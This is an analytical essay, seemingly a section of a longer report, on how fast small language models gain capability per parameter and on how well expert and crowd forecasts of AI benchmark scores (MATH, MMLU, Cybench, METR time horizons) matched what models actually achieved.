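The second developer's model shrinks tenfold in the first year, halving every 3.6 months. This is almost exactly the densing law's rate, and it requires no unusual progress in algorithms. The halving time rises to 7.2 months in the second year and 8.3 in the third. It keeps lengthening towards 9.3 months, because more text barely helps once a model has been trained on thousands of tokens per parameter. Spending more would make little difference, since even with unlimited compute and text, the model would still need 1.8 billion parameters after one year.

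Developers have already used up most of this one-time gain. Qwen3-8B was trained on 30 times as many tokens per parameter as Llama 1 7B. On this account, density should have grown quickly at first and then slowed, as it did among the smallest models. But the calculation covers only loss, which does not capture some of the ways small models have improved on tests.

Distillation probably explains another part of the difference. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because the compute for a student's own training run does not include the compute used for its teacher. This makes sense for measuring training efficiency, but it excludes one of the main ways small models have improved. A forecast of model size based on their figure will tend to be too cautious as long as better teachers keep appearing.

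### The loss figures of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported how well the company's base models since GPT-3.5 predict text from the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed these figures for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

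It is tempting to read this as a sevenfold acceleration in algorithmic progress, but loss does not convert into compute so easily. The conversion depends on the lowest loss that any model could reach on this text, which OpenAI does not know. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, quadrupling the compute cuts the loss above that floor by about 22%. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 for the model that began solving open problems in mathematics. With a floor of 0.5, that drop would be worth about 13 times the compute. With a floor of 0.7, it would be worth about 1,100 times. (Those constants come from ordinary text, so they may not suit code either.)

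The cause of the acceleration is also unclear. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to contributions from AI itself. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that METR should have started from the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the research accumulated in that time all at once and trained on computing power it had not been using. If so, the recent slope is a poor guide to the future rate. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape may be a measurement artifact.

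None of this gives a rate for small models. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, so their lower loss could come from more parameters, more text or better methods, and only better methods would count as algorithmic progress.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, answered with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the article, he also writes that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far less. Meta had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ for its largest Llama 3 model two years earlier. These Claude models are much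 better but used at most 2.6 times the compute, which implies large efficiency gains if improvements in data and post-training count.

Those gains often do not show up in pretraining loss. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, 0.876, and scores 137. A forecaster who followed only loss between 2023 and 2025 would have seen little change at OpenAI and missed the arrival of reasoning models, which also raised small models' scores in early 2025.

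### Do the gains reach small models?

All these estimates describe algorithmic progress as one rate that applies at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT dispute that in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They looked for the innovations behind Epoch AI's estimate, which amounts to a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

Researchers trained small language models with and without improvements such as newer ways of encoding word order or calculating weight updates, and measured the compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but combining all the improvements in one model gave only a 7.9-fold gain, because they partly duplicate one another. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixtures of experts brings the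 total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 in the overall efficiency gain unexplained.

They attribute most of the gap to innovations that help more at larger scale. The most important was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. At a high loss, which a small training run can reach, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At a lower loss it needed 29 times less, and at 2017 compute budgets its estimated advantage is 77-fold. The second such innovation was the move from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size to the Chinchilla rule.

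Extrapolated to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, the gains are:

| Source of gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Kaplan's advice to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total gain. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain could be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that ten years of Moore's law would bring. The extrapolation is long, because the largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters. When they varied the difference in slope between the two designs by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain.

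They conclude that small developers have benefited much less from algorithms than large ones. The same may not be true of small models, because the benefit in their analysis depends on training compute, and small models now use a lot of it. Alibaba's training of Qwen3-8B took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 130 times the 2023 budget in the table. A heavily trained small model may get most of the benefit of a method that works best with large amounts of compute.

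Every model in the Tsinghua team's trend, from Llama 1 onward, is already a Transformer, so the switch to Transformers, the largest gain in the table, contributes nothing to the growth in density since 2023. The Chinchilla rule contributes little, because developers of small models train far beyond it. The remaining gains amount to a factor of 2.6 over eleven years. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, density grew mostly because of things they did not test, above all data, distillation and longer training. The earlier evidence on small models supports the same conclusion.

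They also argue that measured efficiency growth depends on the baseline. If a company builds ever larger mixture-of-experts models, its efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A past rate of algorithmic progress measured from an old starting point therefore does not guarantee any future gain over today's models.

Xiao and colleagues' account of their own law also suggests that density may depend on model size. They write that developers can raise α, the scaling-law exponent that governs how fast loss falls as models grow. A higher α increases density more in larger models. If α rose by 10% and nothing else changed, a 1-billion-parameter model would have a density of about 8 and a 10-billion-parameter model a density of 10. The difference is small, but it conflicts with the hypothesis that models built in the same way are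 equally dense at every size.

### The dispute over Epoch AI's estimate

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, drew on the MIT paper in an essay arguing that people misunderstand figures like Epoch AI's. In his view, a single rate does not show where the improvement came from, and better data account for a large share of it. He does not say that Epoch AI made a mistake or dispute that newer models are far better than older ones trained with the same compute.

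One critic replied that the MIT group had tested six of more than 40 innovations. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, for instance, have published many newer techniques, including dividing a model into smaller experts and Muon, an improved method for calculating updates that alone may halve the compute needed. The MIT researchers answered that both their paper and Epoch AI's stop in 2023, before most of these techniques. This defends the paper well but makes it less useful for explaining progress since then, a period that has no comparable test and in which small models improved most.

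The same critic pointed to DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, Gopher matches two open model families from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute, and no published algorithm obviously explains this. Byrnes thought the example supported his own position, because DeepMind's training data included about 20 times as much text from books, and because an older model that beats newer ones is odd evidence for steady progress in algorithms. He conceded that better-tuned training could explain Gopher's result instead.

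According to Byrnes, Anson Ho, the first author of Epoch AI's 2024 paper, has some quibbles with the MIT paper in his essay *The Least Understood Driver of AI* but endorses its main point about how his own method treats innovations that depend on scale. Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper had already named this as its most important weakness. They assumed that progress was equal at every scale because they had too little data to test it.

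*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also accepts the MIT finding but explains it differently. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were looking for methods to suit the ever larger models they were building. If they had worked mainly on small models, they might have found methods that suit those.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, gives this idea some support. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that since May 2024, 82 successive improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup on the same hardware. The time has halved about every five months, at a scale where the MIT results might suggest slow progress. Some of the speedup comes from software that makes better use of the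 chip without reducing the number of operations, and volunteers can tune everything to one task. Even so, small-scale progress can evidently be fast when enough people work on it.

### Would the largest models keep shrinking?

Frontier models also shrank for a time, which few people had expected. OpenAI's models grew more than a thousandfold from GPT-1 to GPT-3 and another tenfold to GPT-4, which had an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, calculated that if the slower growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had continued, frontier models would have had nearly 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Instead, Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

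Erdil inferred these sizes from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million tokens, while the original GPT-4 cost $60. OpenAI could hardly have served a model of GPT-4's size that fast at that price. Erdil warned that his figure for GPT-4o could be wrong by a factor of two.

If the estimate is right, a better model with a ninth of the parameters replaced GPT-4 after 14 months, which means the parameter count halved every 4.4 months. If the ratio is off by a factor of two in either direction, the halving time is between 3.4 and 6.5 months. The densing law covers only open models, so this is a rough but separate sign of a similar trend inside the leading companies in 2023 and 2024.

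Erdil did not expect it to last. The switch to the Chinchilla rule could happen only once, and he thought demand from users would not jump again as it had after ChatGPT. He also expected larger models to make better use of long reasoning. Small ones may lose the thread or lack the pattern recognition that harder problems need, so their scores rise less as the reasoning budget grows. He made two forecasts:

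- There was about an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, probably due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4.
- There was about a 60% chance that frontier models would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

The first forecast looks wrong on timing, though the companies have not published the model sizes needed to confirm this. OpenAI did release a very large model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says it was widely seen as a disappointment, and Erdil had named GPT-5 and Claude 4 as the next generation. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) cites a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor that recent Claude Opus and GPT models were similar in size to his company's 1.5-trillion-parameter model. He was probably referring to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, both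 from 2026. If these later models were still slightly smaller than GPT-4, the 2025 models probably were too.

He was right about the direction. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and is the first open model larger than GPT-4. The same article puts GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 at around 3 trillion. Li's estimate for GPT-5.5, based on factual recall, is 4.7 trillion, but its margin of error is wide enough to be compatible with that figure. Anthropic's Mythos is rumored to have 10 trillion. Frontier models shrank for about a year, stayed below GPT-4's size for perhaps two more, and then grew past it.

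The second forecast runs until about 2028 and limits growth in model size to tenfold. Measured from GPT-4's size, the limit would be 18 trillion parameters, so even the rumored size of Mythos is within it. Measured from 1.5 trillion, the limit would be 15 trillion, and one more generation of growth could exceed it.

Renewed growth in model size gives small models better teachers. It also shows that the leading companies still find extra parameters worth paying for, even though they know how to build models with high capability density. If density could rise at the law's rate for every ability, a company could match a 10-trillion-parameter model a year later with one of under 1 trillion parameters, and it would have less reason to build the larger model for long-term use.

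### Two forecasts about small models

The clearest public forecast about what a small model will be able to do is a market that Jacob Pfau created on Manifold, where people bet with play money. Manifold's *Is scale unnecessary for intelligence (<10B param human-competitive STEM model before 2030)?* pays out if, before 2030, a single neural network with fewer than 10 billion parameters scores above

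- 75% on GPQA,
- 95% on MATH, and
- 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs to fix in open-source software.

The model may search a fixed database but may not use the internet or consult another AI. It has one minute per question, and memorizing the answers would disqualify it. Pfau set the scores at what he thought an expert in each field would achieve. The market stood at 72% in February 2026, but it had only a few dozen traders, so the figure is more like the result of an informal poll than a forecast from a heavily traded market.

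Small models have since met or come close to two of the three conditions. In March 2026, Qwen3.5-9B was reported to score 81.7% on GPQA Diamond. VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3% on AIME 2026, whose problems are about as hard as the hardest in MATH, so a model under 10 billion parameters should be able to reach 95% on MATH. But a single model has to meet all three conditions, and VibeThinker-3B scored only 70.2% on GPQA Diamond.

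SWE-bench Verified is the harder condition, partly because of the one-minute time limit. A 9-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter could write at most about 22,000 tokens a minute on an RTX 5090. Pfau expects specialized hardware to allow more than 100,000. But fixing a bug also requires opening files and running tests, which a faster chip does little to speed up. With three years remaining, a probability around 70% still seems reasonable. The market could still resolve to "no" because of the time limit, even if small models become expert programmers.

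One trader recorded an argument for "yes" shortly after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, and published it once others had begun to make the same case. He expected developers to distill reasoning into small models using examples that contained all the necessary facts. The small model would then learn to reason with facts it is given, without using parameters to store them. Later research found something similar, that small models gained skills much faster than factual knowledge. The market's rules suit such a model because they allow the use of a database.

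In a bolder forecast, made around August 2025, a LessWrong forum user gave a probability of about 75% that research on models that keep learning while they read would produce a small language model at GPT-4's level before February 1, 2026. The model would update its parameters constantly, so it could take in an effectively unlimited amount of text. Shortly before the deadline, the forecaster listed several papers as signs of progress but was unsure whether the closest one would scale to GPT-4's level. No released model is known to have met the forecast's terms in time.

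The size part of the forecast was easier to meet, since Qwen3-1.7B had already beaten GPT-4's GPQA score in April 2025 with ordinary training followed by distillation. Continual learning did not arrive. One miss on a 75% forecast is weak evidence against a forecaster. Small models did reach the expected level of performance, but they did not need the new method the forecaster had tied it to.

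## Expert forecasts of benchmark scores and what small models achieved

Most forecasts of benchmark scores concern the best model of any size. If a small open model beat the score that forecasters expected from the best model in the world, they must have underestimated small models too. If it fell short, the comparison is inconclusive, because nobody asked forecasters about size and they may still have underestimated small models.

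### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had worked on MATH and MMLU, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform where forecasters compete for prizes. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best scores on MATH, MMLU and two computer-vision tests as of June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. When the forecasts were commissioned, the best models scored 6.9% on MATH and 44% on MMLU.

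The median forecasts for June 2022 were 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%, both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Forecasts for the two vision tests were closer, with one result slightly above the median and the other slightly below.

The MATH record came from a single paper. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper note in *Language models surprised us* (Planned Obsolescence) that Google published its Minerva model one day before the deadline. Until then, the best published score was still about 7%, or about 20% counting an unpublished result. If the deadline had been two days earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked reasonable.

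The same excuse does not apply to the longer forecasts. The median forecasts for MATH were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, and Minerva scored within two points of the 2025 median three years early.

Small prizes may have hurt the contest, as they averaged about $80 per person for each test over all four years. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH performance in 2026 without that limit. Minerva's score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. Steinhardt himself had expected even slower progress than the Hypermind forecasters did.

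Forecasts for June 2023 were better. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the predictions that he and others made the previous summer. Scores reached 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th. The pooled forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but badly missed MMLU again. Their July 2022 median for MMLU was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt estimated would come from just combining the strengths of two existing models.

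### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants, 80 of them experts in various fields and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on general forecasting questions. They made forecasts, tried to persuade each other, and then revised their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI results:

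| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

For each of the three tests, participants gave the scores they placed at certain percentiles, such as the median and the 95th. They were not asked for the probability of the exact result, but joining those points into a curve gives the probability of a result at least as high as the actual one.

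For example, the AI experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%, meaning they saw a 50% chance of a score above 80% and a 5% chance of one above 95%. A straight line between those points gives a 26% chance of a score of 88% or more (50 − 45 × 8/15). On the same line, the reported 21.4% would correspond to a score of about 89.5%. This reconstruction is rough because averaging many people's curves gives a different shape from drawing one curve through the group's medians.

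A difference of a few months can also turn a mild miss into a serious one. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved at 94.8% for the end of 2024. On the same line, a score that high has a probability of only about 6%.

A result that the experts gave a 21% or 25% chance is not much evidence against their forecasts, and the QuALITY score was close to their median. The three tests are far from independent, because one strong model can set all three records. If they were independent, the chance of all three scores being this high would be 2.3% by the experts' probabilities and 0.13% by the superforecasters'. If they always moved together, the chances would be 21.4% and 7.2%. The superforecasters clearly underestimated the scores, and the experts probably did too, but by less.

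Many of the superforecasters had also started with outdated information. In the first round, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%. Steinhardt attributes this to them missing Minerva, which had already reached 50.3%. One participant who knew about both Minerva and Steinhardt's contest wrote, "I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress."

### Did small models alone beat the forecasts?

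In 2022 no small open model came close to the forecasts. Google's Minerva model with 8 billion parameters scored 14.1% on MATH with one answer per problem, above the 12.7% that forecasters expected from the best model of any size, but Google never released the model.

By 2024 small open models could do much better. The table pairs median forecasts for MATH in 2024 and 2025 with a small or mid-sized open model that, according to its developer, had passed the forecast score by the target date. Smaller models may have passed some of them too, so the sizes listed are upper limits on the size needed.

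| Forecast | Median | Open model above the median | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind 2021, for June 2024 | 31% | DeepSeekMath 7B, February 2024 | 51.7% |
| Hypermind 2021, for June 2025 | 52% | Qwen3-0.6B, April 2025 | 77.6% |
| Tournament AI experts 2022, for 2024 | 80% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, September 2024 | 83.6% |
| Metaculus 2023, for the end of 2024 | 88.9% | QwQ-32B-Preview, November 2024 | 90.6% |

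Even small models clearly exceeded the 2021 forecasts. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, beat the median forecast for 2025 by 25 points. The later forecasts were harder for small models to beat. Exceeding the experts' forecast of 80% required a 7-billion-parameter model built for mathematics, and no small open model is known to have done so by the middle of 2024. Exceeding the Metaculus median of August 2023 required a mid-sized model that reasons at length.

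Contamination could reverse the narrow leads of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and QwQ, but probably not the wide leads of DeepSeekMath and Qwen3-0.6B. MATH has been public since 2021, and three of the four models were specialized for mathematics or reasoning, so their developers had strong reason to train on similar problems. In Meta's experiment, Llama 3 8B gained 6.4% from practice problems. An effect that large would erase the two narrow leads but leave the other two models well above the medians.

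Developers have also changed how they run the test. Minerva scored 50.3% by majority vote over many answers per problem, but at best 33.6% with one answer. The models in the table answered each problem once, but Qwen3-0.6B and QwQ wrote out long reasoning first, which few people expected in 2021. Their scores also come from a 500-problem subset of MATH, which gives scores like these a sampling error of three to four points, so QwQ's lead of 1.7 points could be due to chance. The base version of Qwen3-8B beat the 2021 forecast without long reasoning, scoring 60.8%.

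None of these scores relied on a calculator or a program, which would have made the comparison unfair. Many contest problems become easy with a short script that tries a thousand options. In August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% on MATH, but in the comments on Steinhardt's post, one of the test's creators objected to counting that score.

Small models did much worse against the forecasts for MMLU. Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, and a year later Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.4%. The Metaculus forecast from August 2023 was a best score of 90.2% for 2024, and Qwen2.5-14B, from September 2024, scored 79.7%. MMLU depends more than MATH does on factual knowledge, which small models have been slowest to gain.

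### The survey on 2025

In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict AI progress in 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results on five tests. The last column below is the expected gain divided by the actual gain, both measured from the best score once OpenAI had announced its o3 model in December 2024.

| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain as a share of actual gain |
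|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, though the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks. Forecasters overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close based on a result of 66.3%, but that result was later corrected to 72.6%, which means the forecast was further off.

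The forecast for Cybench had the largest error, at 20 points. In relative terms, that error was about as large as the one in the 2021 forecast for MMLU, where the predicted gain was 56% of the actual gain. In the 2021 forecast for MATH, the predicted gain was only 13% of the actual gain.

As far as is known, no small model exceeded any of these median forecasts. On SWE-bench Verified, no model of any size reached the median of 88%. On RE-Bench and FrontierMath, the best model only just passed the median, and models that fit on one graphics card were then 6 to 12 months behind. Because of this lag, a small model is unlikely to exceed a forecast within a year if the forecast is roughly right about the best models.

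The forecasters were not typical of AI researchers. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected such machines later were about as accurate as the rest.

Staff of the AI Futures Project, a group known for forecasting very fast progress, predicted Cybench scores particularly well, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their worst forecasts were for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they overestimated scores. They seem to have expected faster progress in general, which made their forecasts more accurate for Cybench but less accurate for the other two.

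### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey in January 2026, but its questions run to the end of the year, so nobody can score it fully yet. Cotra, who came third in the survey on 2025, published her own predictions for 2026 in mid-January. They included METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that her time-horizon forecast looked clearly too conservative by early March.

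The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others about monthly since 2025. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% a few weeks after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert forecast.

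This miss is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader of that article pointed out, the set has only 15 problems. The four leading models at the time of the survey had solved one each, covering three different problems in total, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 5 out of 15 has a sampling error of about 24 percentage points either way, so it is weak evidence of a large jump in ability. The question also counts the highest score on any of the changing problem sets, which will tend to be high when there are many small, noisy tests. Forecasters should have allowed for that, but failing to do so is a different mistake from underestimating AI.

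The forecast the panel made between April 20 and May 11, 2026, is harder to explain away. It was for the longest time horizon by the end of the year at 80% success instead of 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, starting from 1.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated the time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

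Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon kept that pace after Mythos, it would be around 12 hours by early December, more than three times the medians. This estimate is an extrapolation from METR's November figures, which are for 50% success and use new, harder tasks.

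Small models have probably not passed those medians. If the lag is about ten months, a model that fits on one graphics card would be nearly three doublings behind, at less than two hours. The true figure could be lower, since small models tend to trail by more on long programming tasks than on short questions.

### Why forecasters missed

Some forecasters paid too little attention to trends. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations given for Cybench forecasts and found that many cited the test's difficulty instead of extrapolating from earlier scores. Many also thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking, which would have kept the official record low. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better over 38 questions on all topics than a simple rule that continued the current trend. That result is due in large part to slow-moving quantities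 and unlikely events that did not happen, so it does not show that the rule would have worked for AI tests.

Following the trend would have failed on MATH, because the 2021 trend implied that a score of 40% would require 10³⁵ parameters. Anyone who had followed it more closely than the Hypermind forecasters would have done worse. The time-horizon forecasts of 2026 had a related problem. The panel's medians implied doubling every seven months, which was close to the long-run rate METR had published in 2025, but growth had already sped up.

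Forecasters also expected tests that are hard for people to stay hard for machines. Steinhardt was surprised that anyone predicted 52% on MATH by 2025, partly because most people would score below half. But a reader of Planned Obsolescence who went through the problems judged many, perhaps most, to be routine. The people tested for comparison had one hour for 20 problems and no calculator, so their scores may reflect time pressure as much as difficulty.

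A sudden rise also had a precedent in LAMBADA, an earlier test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who looked at results on other new tests would still have had no reason to name 50% as the most likely result for MATH, but would have given it much more than a tiny chance.

New training methods explain the largest misses best. Minerva combined a large model with extra training on mathematical text, step-by-step solutions and voting among answers. For the next rise, from Minerva's score to 69.6%, Steinhardt made a rough breakdown:

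| Source of the gain | Points |
|---|---|
| Training on step-by-step solutions that reached the right answer | 8 |
| A larger model | 5 |
| A better balance of model size and training data | 4 |
| More training data | 2 |
| Less training specific to mathematics | −1 |

He had listed most of these in advance but had forgotten that new models would also train on more data. The largest item matters most for small models because it does not depend on model size. Developers later trained the small reasoning models of 2025 on much longer solutions of the same kind, written by larger models. A forecaster in 2022 who took that item seriously could have guessed that small models would do well in mathematics too.

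Hypermind's second miss on MMLU came when GPT-4 set a record mainly by being larger and better trained, with no special technique for the test. Forecasters had known for years that developers were building larger models, so unforeseen methods do not explain the miss.

### Better forecasts or easier questions?

The medians for 2025 were much closer to the actual scores than those for 2022, but more than the forecasters' skill had changed. The 2025 survey looked only one year ahead, while most of the 2021 forecasts looked two to four years ahead. Its participants also had better information. Of the 413 people on its leaderboard, 275 made their forecasts after OpenAI had announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Hypermind's 2021 forecasters had to make theirs before the jump in MATH scores.

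The choice of respondents may matter even more. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and X account, so its participants follow AI closely. The expert panel is broader, and its median forecasts for late 2025 and 2026 were still too low. This suggests that people who follow AI closely have learned, more than the wider group of experts, to expect fast progress on benchmarks.

Steinhardt's record gives the fairest comparison because the tests stayed the same. In 2021 he underestimated progress on both MATH and MMLU, but when he forecast again a year later, both results fell near the middle of his distributions. He thinks this was partly because he put in more effort, replacing an informal impression with a written forecast and reasons. Two forecasts by one person are weak evidence, and he made them just after Minerva had shown how quickly MATH scores could rise.

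Forecasters do not always underestimate progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias in a large pool of Metaculus forecasts about AI. Cotra and Piper describe a 2016 survey in which AI researchers expected faster progress in games and robotics than occurred, but slower progress in language and programming. The researchers expected a program to be able to write simple sorting code in about 2026, five years after one could. In the 2022 tournament, both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture. The underestimates are therefore concentrated in what language models do, which is also where small models have improved most, and the errors on MATH and MMLU do not come from general caution about technology.

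None of these contests can show whether anyone foresaw the growth in capability density. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, calls for frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, with a record of how accurate each type of forecaster is. Adding a size limit to some of the questions would take little extra work. It would be useful to have forecasters predict the best score by an open model with fewer than 10 billion parameters on a test where such models still score below 20%. The rules would state in advance how to count parameters and how many reasoning tokens the model may use.
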